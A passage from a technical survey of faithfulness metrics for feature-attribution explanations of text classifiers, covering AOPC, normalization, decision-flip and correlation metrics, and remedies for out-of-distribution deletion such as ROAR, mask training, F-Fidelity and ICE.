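Papers also compute sufficiency in two ways. DeYoung and colleagues and Chan and colleagues keep only the top tokens. Edin and colleagues remove tokens one at a time, starting with the lowest-scored, and average the falls over all the removals. The two procedures produce mostly the same texts, since removing the lowest-scored word of four is the same as keeping the top three. Keeping one, two, three and then four words of the four-word model gives falls of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.25. Removing one, two, three and then four words gives falls of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50. The averages differ because the first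 includes the full text and the second includes the empty one.

The gap grows if the test stops at 50%, as it does with the percentages above. Keeping only the top 1% to 50% of tokens tests the model on at most half of each text, while removing the lowest 1% to 50% leaves at least half in place. Readers therefore need to know which procedure a paper used to measure "sufficiency".

### Counting removals until the decision flips

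Comprehensiveness measures changes in probability, but a user may care more about whether the predicted class would change. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, use two metrics for this:

- The most-informative-token metric is 1 if removing the single highest-scored token changes the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
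- The fraction-of-tokens metric is the share of tokens that one must remove, from the highest score down, before the predicted class changes. Lower is better.

Suppose the four-word model predicts "positive" whenever its output is above 0.5. After the fourth word is removed, the output is 0.6, so the model still predicts "positive" and the first metric is 0. Removing the second word as well lowers the output to 0.3, so the decision flips after two of the four words, a fraction of 0.5. If the words are removed in the reverse order, the decision flips only at the third word, a fraction of 0.75.

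Over a dataset, the first metric is the percentage of predictions that change. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, treats a low percentage as a sign that the top-ranked token was not decisive for the model. That reading is fair, but a low percentage doesn't mean the scores are wrong, because there may be no decisive token. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's ordinary models, removing the top token flipped between 5.4% and 11.7% of predictions on average, depending on the type of attention and the ranking method. Serrano and Smith (2019) found a similar pattern in *Is Attention Interpretable?* and suggest that evidence is often spread across a document. For example, a question about sport might mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

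Serrano and Smith introduced the idea behind the fraction-of-tokens metric, although they erased items at the network's attention layer rather than words from the text. Ideally they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision, but there are far too many sets to check, so they compared rankings with one another. If a second ranking flips the decision with fewer removals, the first has not put the most important items at the top. Ranking by gradient flipped the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention weight for more than half of the texts in 10 of the 16 models whose attention layer received words or sentences already mixed with their context.

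Some decisions never flip, because the model assigns even an empty input to the class it originally predicted. Serrano and Smith exclude these cases, while Chan and colleagues give them the worst score, 1. If the decision flips for eight texts out of ten after 20% of their tokens are removed and never flips for the other two, the average is 0.2 with those two excluded and 0.36 with them scored as 1.

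### Metrics that use the sizes of the scores

All the metrics so far depend only on the order of the tokens. Suppose a method scores the fourth word of the four-word model at 0.97, the second at 0.02, the first at 0.01 and the third at 0. The order is right, so comprehensiveness is still 0.75 and every other number above is unchanged. But a reader of the heatmap would think the fourth word accounts for almost all of the output, when it accounts for only 0.4 of it.

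Two correlation metrics are sensitive to such errors. Chan and colleagues give formulas for both and trace them to *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes the AIX360 software toolkit. In these formulas, ρ is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers plotted against each other form a rising straight line and −1 when they form a falling one.

The faithfulness correlation removes each token on its own:

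CORR = −ρ(scores, outputs after removing each token alone)

In the four-word model, the correct scores from highest to lowest are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and removing each word alone leaves outputs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation between scores and outputs is −1, so CORR is 1, the best possible value. With the distorted scores, CORR drops to 0.79.

Monotonicity adds the tokens to an empty text from the lowest score up, and pairs each token's score with the output just after that token arrives:

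MONO = ρ(scores, outputs as tokens accumulate)

For the correct scores, the outputs are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, again from the highest-scored word to the lowest, and MONO is 0.989. MONO is slightly below 1 here because each output includes the contributions of all the words added earlier, so the outputs do not increase linearly with the word scores.

A correlation is unaffected if all the scores double, so neither metric checks whether a score of 0.4 really stands for 0.4 units of output. Infidelity does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give its formula, which Yeh and colleagues proposed. When every change to the input is a removal of words, it amounts to

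infidelity = average of (sum of the removed words' scores − observed fall in output)²

and lower is better. The average runs over a set of removals that the user chooses. If these are the four single words, the correct scores have an infidelity of 0 and the distorted ones 0.11. As with the definition of faithfulness by Madsen and colleagues, removing only single words makes the test too easy for occlusion.

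### Perfect explanations with different scores

A faithfulness metric ought to give two perfect explanations the same score. Edin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not, using the four-word model and a second one:

f(x) = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The second model also outputs 1.0 when all four words are present, but it ignores the first word and relies mostly on the third. Both models are linear, so their coefficients are the correct scores. Edin and colleagues calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for each model. The table adds the other metrics, calculated as above.

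| Metric | Better | Coefficients 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | Coefficients 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency, removing the lowest first | lower | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency, keeping the highest | lower | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Area under deletion curve | lower | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| Area under insertion curve | higher | 0.625 | 0.775 |
| Flip after removing the top token | higher | 0 | 1 |
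| Fraction of tokens to flip | lower | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 1 | 1 |
| Infidelity, single words | lower | 0 | 0 |

The two explanations score equally only on the last two metrics. On all the others the second model scores better, only because it relies on fewer words. The difference is largest for the decision flips, where one explanation fails the first test completely and the other passes. The table also shows how easy it is to misread whether a higher or lower score is better. In *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit for comparing attribution methods on text, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) put an arrow beside each metric to show which is better.

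Edin and colleagues accept that it may well be desirable for a model to rely on few words, but argue that researchers should measure this separately, for example with entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly. The first model's scores have an entropy of 1.85 bits and the second's 1.16 bits.

Hints of the problem appeared in the work on images. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose along with a network's accuracy during training, and saw this as a promising way to judge a network without labelled data. It also means that a change in AOPC may reflect a change in the network rather than in the quality of its heatmaps. Petsiuk and colleagues tested four methods on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and attributed the better results on ResNet50 to its being the better classifier. Insertion scores were better on ResNet50, where *RISE* scored 0.727 compared with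 0.666 on VGG16, but all four methods had better deletion scores on VGG16. This is possibly because these areas ignore the starting probability, so a less confident classifier tends to have a smaller area under both curves.

The issue matters most for papers that claim to have made a model easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021), a second paper by Chrysostomou and Aletras, is one of them. It adds a training objective meant to make a model's explanations more faithful. It also reports that, on a dataset of medical trials with attention weights as the scores, flipping a decision required removing 25% of the tokens for the ordinary model and 14% for the new one. Edin and colleagues suspect that decision-flip metrics share the weakness of AOPC. The explanations may have improved, but a model that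 had merely learned to rely on fewer words would produce the same change.

### How interactions between words set the limits

The way a model combines words matters as much as how many it uses. Edin and colleagues compare two more models with four words each, which extend the earlier "or" and "and" examples:

"or" model: f(x) = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

"and" model: f(x) = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

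Nobody can determine the correct scores by looking at these formulas, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC. The table gives an example order for each.

| Model | Order of removal | Falls after 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "or", highest | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "or", lowest | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
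| "and", highest | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
| "and", lowest | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

The first removal never has an effect in the "or" model but always breaks a pair in the "and" model. As a result, the worst possible explanation of the "and" model has higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best possible explanation of the "or" model (0.6), so comparing the two models' scores does not show which model has the better explanation.

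Edin and colleagues expect the correlation metrics to handle interactions poorly too. The "or" model is an extreme case. Removing any one word leaves its output at 1.0, and correlation with a constant is undefined, so CORR has no value.

Even within the "or" model, no ranking gets the best value of both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Ranking the words 1, 2, 3, 4 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4, while ranking them 2, 4, 1, 3 gives 0.425 and 0.325. The first ranking is therefore better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and the second is better on sufficiency, where lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues show that this kind of reversal between the two metrics is possible in general.

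### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to report where a score lies between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The formula printed in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but their algorithm subtracts the lower limit. This report follows the algorithm, so every score falls between 0 and 1. After normalization, both linear models get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible values. An AOPC of 0.6 on the "or" model becomes 1, while a higher AOPC of 0.7 on the "and" model becomes (0.7 − 0.65)/0.275 = 0.18.

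The limits are hard to find. The exact version of the method, NAOPC-exact, tries all N! orders of N words. For 12 words, the longest texts on which Edin and colleagues used it, that is about 479 million orders. An exact search needs far fewer model runs, because the output depends only on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. There are 4,096 ways to choose which of 12 words are missing, so a program could run the model once for each and find the best and worst orders from the stored outputs. But a 50-word review would still need more than a quadrillion runs.

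For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which explores only the most promising orders. To find the upper limit, it proceeds as follows:

1. Try removing each word on its own and keep the B words whose removal lowers the output most.
2. Extend each of these B partial orders by every remaining word, add up the falls so far, and again keep the best B.
3. Repeat until no words are left, and take the highest average.

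A second search that keeps the lowest totals finds the lower limit. Together, the two searches take about B·N² runs of the model, compared with N + 1 for the plain AOPC.

A small beam can miss the true limit when words interact. In the "or" model, removing any single word has no effect, so a search with B = 1 picks its first word arbitrarily. If it picks the third, it picks the fourth next, because removing both lowers the output by 0.3. This gives an AOPC of 0.4, well below the true upper limit of 0.6. With B = 4, the search keeps all four possible first words and finds the true limit. Edin and colleagues choose B by starting at 1 and doubling it until the limits stay the same for two rounds in a row.

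A beam of 5 was enough on most of their data. With that setting and BERT, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor. News articles from the AG-News dataset needed a beam of 1,000, which means 200 times as many runs for a text of the same length. Edin and colleagues speculate that the classifiers for this dataset change their output only when several words are removed together, as in the "or" model, but did not test this. The limits do not depend on the attribution method, so researchers can calculate them once for a given model and dataset and reuse them.

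### What normalization changed on twelve models

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve publicly available classifiers. The classifiers were versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all from 2018 or 2019 and with at most 124 million parameters. Each classified reviews from Yelp, IMDB or SST-2 by sentiment, news articles from AG-News by topic, or sentence pairs from SNLI by whether one sentence follows from the other.

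The limits varied about as much as we would expect from the toy models. On 339 short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

To see whether this affected the conclusions, Edin and colleagues ranked the models, and separately the attribution methods, once by AOPC and once by normalized AOPC on longer texts. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings in each case, which is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if half the pairs keep their order, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

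| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalization reordered the models more than the methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept their order exactly, although Edin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across all datasets. Only three of the twelve models classify SNLI, and only three classify AG-News. With three models, a single swap of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33. The low correlations for sufficiency on Yelp and SST-2 are more persuasive. A correlation of 0.47 means that about one pair of models in four changed order.

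The methods mostly keep their order because, for one model and one text, normalization subtracts the same number from every method's AOPC and divides by the same number, which cannot change which method is ahead. The order can change only in the average over many texts, because each text has its own limits. If AOPC can range from 0 to 0.8 on one text and from 0 to 0.2 on another, the same difference in AOPC counts four times as much on the second text after normalization.

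| Method | AOPC, first text | AOPC, second text | Average AOPC | Average after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.7 |

Method A wins on the raw average because the first text has the wider range and so counts for more. After normalization, both texts count equally and method B wins. Edin and colleagues consider normalization unnecessary when comparing methods on a single model, but acknowledge that they tested too few models and tasks to be sure. Some caution seems warranted for comprehensiveness on SNLI, where the correlation was 0.81.

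They recommend always normalizing when comparing models, even models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. The effect was larger on short texts. They suspect that models use only a few words of a long text, so most removals change nothing. We can illustrate this by adding 96 words that have no effect to each of the two linear toy models. Comprehensiveness becomes 0.990 for the first and 0.996 for the second, and sufficiency becomes 0.020 and 0.014, so the gap between the models shrinks from 0.15 to 0.006.

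Large differences between models remained after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best method was DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through every layer of a transformer. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB but 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. All eight methods did worse on that RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest the model may violate assumptions the methods share, such as that words contribute independently, but they did not examine its inner workings.

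Normalization also cannot correct for how the removals themselves affect a model. Edin and colleagues replaced removed words with a mask token, except in GPT-2, which has no mask token, so they used its end-of-text token instead. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, which suggests that the order of removal hardly mattered. They suspect that an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces.

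## Do deletion tests measure the explanation or the model's reaction to damaged text?

When a researcher deletes the highest-scored words of a review and the probability of "positive" falls, it may be because the model lost the information it was using, or because the remaining text is so unlike the model's training data that the output means little. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's response to such out-of-distribution text as extrapolation, because nothing in training determined what the response should be.

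The model's reaction to damaged input can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. The same kind of network, trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the first network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

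### Confidence on a few leftover words

With text, the reverse can happen, and a model can stay confident after the information is removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the lowest-scored word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One of their models, which predates transformers, answered questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When they cut the question to the single word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

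This was typical, with the shortened questions averaging 2.27 words and the shortened sentence in SNLI's sentence pairs averaging 1.50. Unlike the model, crowdworkers did much worse with the shortened questions, and their F1 on the reading task fell from 80.58 to 31.72. Feng and colleagues also showed workers two shortened versions of each input, one made by removing words at random, and the workers chose each about equally often.

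Such results make sufficiency hard to interpret. A heatmap that ranked "did" first would get a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the score of 0 for keeping the whole question.

Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the attribution scores. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and ordinary training doesn't teach them to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained the models further to be uncertain on shortened inputs, the shortest questions that kept the original answer grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on average, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. But if the model is at fault, a deletion test that exposes the fault may be measuring the model's behaviour correctly.

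### What a single trained model can tell us

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because the researcher replaced some words and that changed the output. A model that had seen such inputs in training might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model. They are replying to Hooker and colleagues, who had argued that without retraining, nobody can tell whether lost information or unfamiliar input caused the drop.

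Hase and colleagues' own objection is about what people take the scores to mean. Users expect attribution scores to reflect what a model learned from its data, but that data has little influence on the output when an input is out of distribution. The output then depends more on factors such as the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples, and the model prior, the tendencies a model has before it learns from the data. Hase and colleagues call scores on these inputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey something other than what people expect.

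They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, we replace it with a mask token, so the input is just that token, whatever the word was. Mask tokens appeared in BERT's original training, but never with a sentiment label, so the model's output for one is largely arbitrary. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but give the mask token 0.90 and 0.20. The score for "superb" is then 0.08 in one copy and 0.78 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. Comprehensiveness would differ in the same way.

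This argument seems right, and it changes what a remedy has to do. Deletion tests on an ordinary model accurately measure how that model reacts to deletion, but they may not show which words it learned to rely on.

### What should stand in for a missing word?

The rule for filling the gap is called the replacement function. Hase and colleagues compared five of them on BERT and RoBERTa, using SNLI and SST-2 (a set of short film reviews), with ten random seeds for each model and dataset. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since every function removes the same share of tokens, they take a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the input is further from the training data.

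| Replacement function | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The whole text, with attention to the removed tokens switched off | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A mask token in each gap | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text with no gaps | Up to 4.72 points below attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | An all-zero embedding in each gap | Up to 10.45 points below mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
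| Marginalizing | Several texts whose gaps another language model has filled, with the predictions combined | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The last result is surprising, because filling the gaps with plausible words should produce the most natural text. Sarpong and Commey say the principled fix is to keep the changed inputs realistic, but this requires a second model that also needs checking. A plausible word can also mislead, for example if the second model completes "This movie is ___" with "terrible".

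The comparison also put marginalizing at a disadvantage. For the other four functions, Hase and colleagues made ten random selections of words per text and took the majority prediction, but they made only one for marginalizing because it was so slow. With 80% of the words removed, ten selections together cover about 89% of the text, while a single selection covers 20%. Some of the ten-point gap may come from this difference.

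For models with ordinary training, Hase and colleagues recommend hiding tokens with the attention mask or replacing them with the mask token. That advice may not hold for models trained without mask tokens, such as GPT-2.

### Training on masked copies

The main remedy Hase and colleagues propose is to train the model on masked text so that such text becomes familiar. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. On SNLI, this raised BERT's accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement functions. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

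Adding masked copies to the training data also changed the faithfulness scores. The table gives BERT's accuracy on complete texts and LIME's comprehensiveness, in percentage points, with and without those copies in training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, masked copies | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
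| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 | 33.86 | 22.06 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 | 47.60 | 33.97 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 | 39.75 | 28.57 |

LIME's comprehensiveness fell on all six datasets. Scores also tended to get worse when Hase and colleagues searched directly for high-scoring explanations. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs inflate the metrics, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1. They warn against choosing ordinary models just because those models seem easier to explain.

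Another possible explanation for the change in scores is that removing the model's most important words really matters less after this training. A masked copy keeps its label even when the decisive word is missing, so the model learns to predict from whatever words are left. Edin and colleagues' warning about comparing comprehensiveness between models also applies here. Not every score moved in the same direction, since the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients on SNLI rose from 34.01 to 43.22. The experiment shows that the metrics depend heavily on how the model was trained, but it does not show how much of an ordinary model's score is an artefact.

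### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' answer was to train a new model for every damaged dataset. They call the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
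3. Train a new network from scratch on each version and measure its accuracy on test images damaged in the same way. Repeat this five times, because training runs differ.
4. Compare the results with those for pixels removed at random.

If the scores identify the important pixels, the new networks should do worse than those trained on randomly damaged images. Gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random on this test across three large image collections. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates did much better.

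Hooker and colleagues accept the objection that the new network is not the one the scores were meant to explain, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR.

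But the original model may well have needed the "uninformative" features. All 16 contained the same large random noise, so a linear model could use some features to subtract the noise from others. A version with three features shows how:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = 2z + η, x₃ = η

The label is positive when z is above 0, and η is noise, usually much larger than z. A model that computes x₂ − x₃ gets 2z and is always right. If we set x₃ to zero, the same model gets 2z + η, which is mostly noise, so its accuracy drops sharply. If we retrain without x₃, the new model can compute x₂ − x₁ = z and is always right again. ROAR therefore correctly shows that the task can be solved without x₃, but a developer who wants to know what a particular model used needs the test without retraining, which correctly shows that the first model relied on x₃.

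A good ROAR score can also mislead. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. This is probably because the test removes whole patches of an image when it follows a blurred map, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. These experiments all used images. Attribution methods that give neighbouring words similar scores might gain the same advantage on text, but that would need a separate test.

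### Redundant words

Retraining causes a further problem when a text contains the same evidence twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", either "great" or "liked" is enough to show that the review is positive. Suppose a model relies only on "great", and a faithful method gives "great" the highest score. After we mask "great" throughout the data and retrain, the new model can learn to use "liked", so its accuracy barely falls and ROAR makes the faithful method look unfaithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and suggest looking for a sudden drop as more of the input is removed.

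*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to text and addressed this problem with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores on the masked texts, masks another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, so Recursive ROAR masks it next. On the artificial data with 16 features, with a linear model's weights as the scores, Recursive ROAR matched the results of the ideal removal order, while plain ROAR did not. On a set of hospital notes with many redundancies, only the recursive version showed the gradient to be faithful.

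Madsen, Meade and colleagues summarize the result as a relative area between curves, or RACU:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

Suppose accuracy is 0.9 on intact texts and 0.5 with everything masked. Masking half the tokens lowers accuracy to 0.8 if they are chosen at random and to 0.6 if they are the highest-scored. If we join these points with straight lines, the first area is 0.10 and the second is 0.25, so RACU is 40%. A negative RACU means that masking the highest-scored tokens did less damage than masking random ones. For RoBERTa, the RACU of integrated gradients ranged from 56.7% on SNLI to −27.9% on a set of artificial stories, although the second figure is very uncertain.

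Recomputing the scores deals with redundancy in the data but moves the test further from the original model. Each round explains a new model, so if the original never used "liked", we learn nothing about the original from the later rounds. Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept that they evaluate an architecture on a task rather than a particular trained model.

The pattern of deletions can also reveal the correct label. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained image classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. In text, the scores explain the correct label, so "bad" may score high in negative reviews and be deleted from them, but remain in positive ones such as "not bad at all". A retrained model can then learn that "bad" means positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than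 it is, but never more faithful.

### Models built to accept masks

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) drop retraining and train the model to accept masks from the start. Their procedure resembles that of Hase and colleagues, but covers every amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The same model then produces every score and every output in the recursive test.

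They tried this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts, though training took about twice as many passes through the data. On fully masked texts, ordinary models did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common class, a clear sign that these inputs were out of distribution. Models trained with masks did about as well as that rule, as expected when a text contains no words.

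Random masking in training does not guarantee that a model can handle the removal of the particular words an attribution method selects. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar checked this with a statistical test that compares the model's internal activations on test texts masked this way with its activations on randomly masked texts. The test flagged problems in ordinary models but hardly any in models trained with masking. It can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it does not prove that the inputs are familiar to the model.

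The table compares RACU for the two approaches, both with RoBERTa. The bAbI-2 dataset consists of questions about artificial stories.

| Method | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | SST-2, trained with masks | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, trained with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 26.1% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 96.3% |
| Input times gradient, without signs | 18.6% | 23.5% | 48.1% | 92.0% |
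| Integrated gradients, without signs | 32.9% | 45.3% | 42.0% | 98.3% |

All the scores are higher without retraining, perhaps partly because no labels leak. The ranking of methods can also change, as on bAbI-2, where integrated gradients went from last place to roughly level with the plain gradient. The choice of remedy can therefore affect which attribution method a developer picks.

The drawback is that the model must be trained this way before the test. Applying the procedure to a model already in use again produces a different model. The procedure also suits models such as RoBERTa, whose original training included masks, better than models that predict the next token. Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen and colleagues trained with masks from the start, does not need the extra step.

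### Fine-tuning a copy and removing less

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a maximum share β, and never removes more than that share in the test. Suppose β is 10%, a text has 100 tokens, and the explanation consists of the 40 highest-scored tokens. The test removes at most 10 of those 40, chosen at random, and averages the results over several random choices. The fine-tuning doesn't use any attribution scores, so the gaps cannot leak labels as they do in ROAR, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

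To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues replaced increasing amounts of a good explanation with noise, so that they knew the correct order from best to worst. They then correlated that order with the order each metric produced when the top-scored features were removed. A perfect metric gets −1. For one attribution method on small photographs, F-Fidelity got −0.60, plain deletion got 0.81, and ROAR got 0.99, which means ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards.

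With a recurrent network on the text datasets SST-2 and BoolQ, plain deletion already averaged −1.00 across different amounts of removal, which left no room for improvement. F-Fidelity scored −0.99 and −1.00. Zheng and colleagues did not run ROAR on text. Distinguishing an explanation from a noisier copy of itself is also easier than comparing two attribution methods that make different mistakes. So the evidence that F-Fidelity improves on plain deletion comes from other kinds of data, mainly images.

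### Testing the model as it is

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, point out that F-Fidelity measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood damaged inputs. Someone auditing a model in use wants to know about the model as it is. *ICE* therefore leaves the model unchanged and checks whether the result holds when the replacement function changes.

The test keeps the highest-scored 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other texts. It repeats this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve the prediction less well than the explanation does. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the difference. With replacement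 tokens in the gaps, the score is 0.61, which preserves 39%. The win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement.

Comparing an explanation with random sets of words helps because the text is equally damaged in both cases. If any 20% of the words would have preserved the prediction, the explanation gets no credit for doing so. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. With deletion, the explanation did worse than random words (a win rate below 50%) in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. About half of those 18 had win rates above 45%, though, which is close to chance.

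The replacement function often affected the win rate. For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement tokens. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching functions moved an explanation across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, while replacement tokens usually gave higher ones on long film reviews. For GPT-2 on short reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% when a token for unknown words filled the gaps, so a replacement similar to the best one for BERT can work poorly for GPT-2.

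Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two replacement functions and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, but agreement does not prove that the inputs were familiar to the model. In their example, the text with replacement tokens is "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". Large language models may also react to strange text in ways that smaller classifiers do not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) mentions refusing to answer as one such reaction.

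The remedies differ in which model they test, and so in what a developer can learn from them.

| Test | Model it runs on | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | The original | How does this model react when these words are missing? |
| Deletion after training with masks | The original, if its developer trained it this way | Do the scores identify the words that this model learned to rely on? |
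| ROAR | New models | Do the scores identify information that a new model cannot replace? |
| Recursive ROAR | A series of new models | Does the attribution method keep finding informative words for this architecture and task? |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | Do the scores identify words that matter to a copy that can handle gaps? |
| Random sets with two replacement functions | The original | Do these words preserve the prediction better than random ones, whatever fills the gaps? |

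Only training with masks lets a developer test the model in use on inputs it has learned to handle, but it requires planning before the model is trained. Researchers still publish results without any of these corrections. For example, *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures fidelity by masking the five highest-scored tokens in inputs to ordinary versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

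## How can one tell whether a faithfulness metric works?

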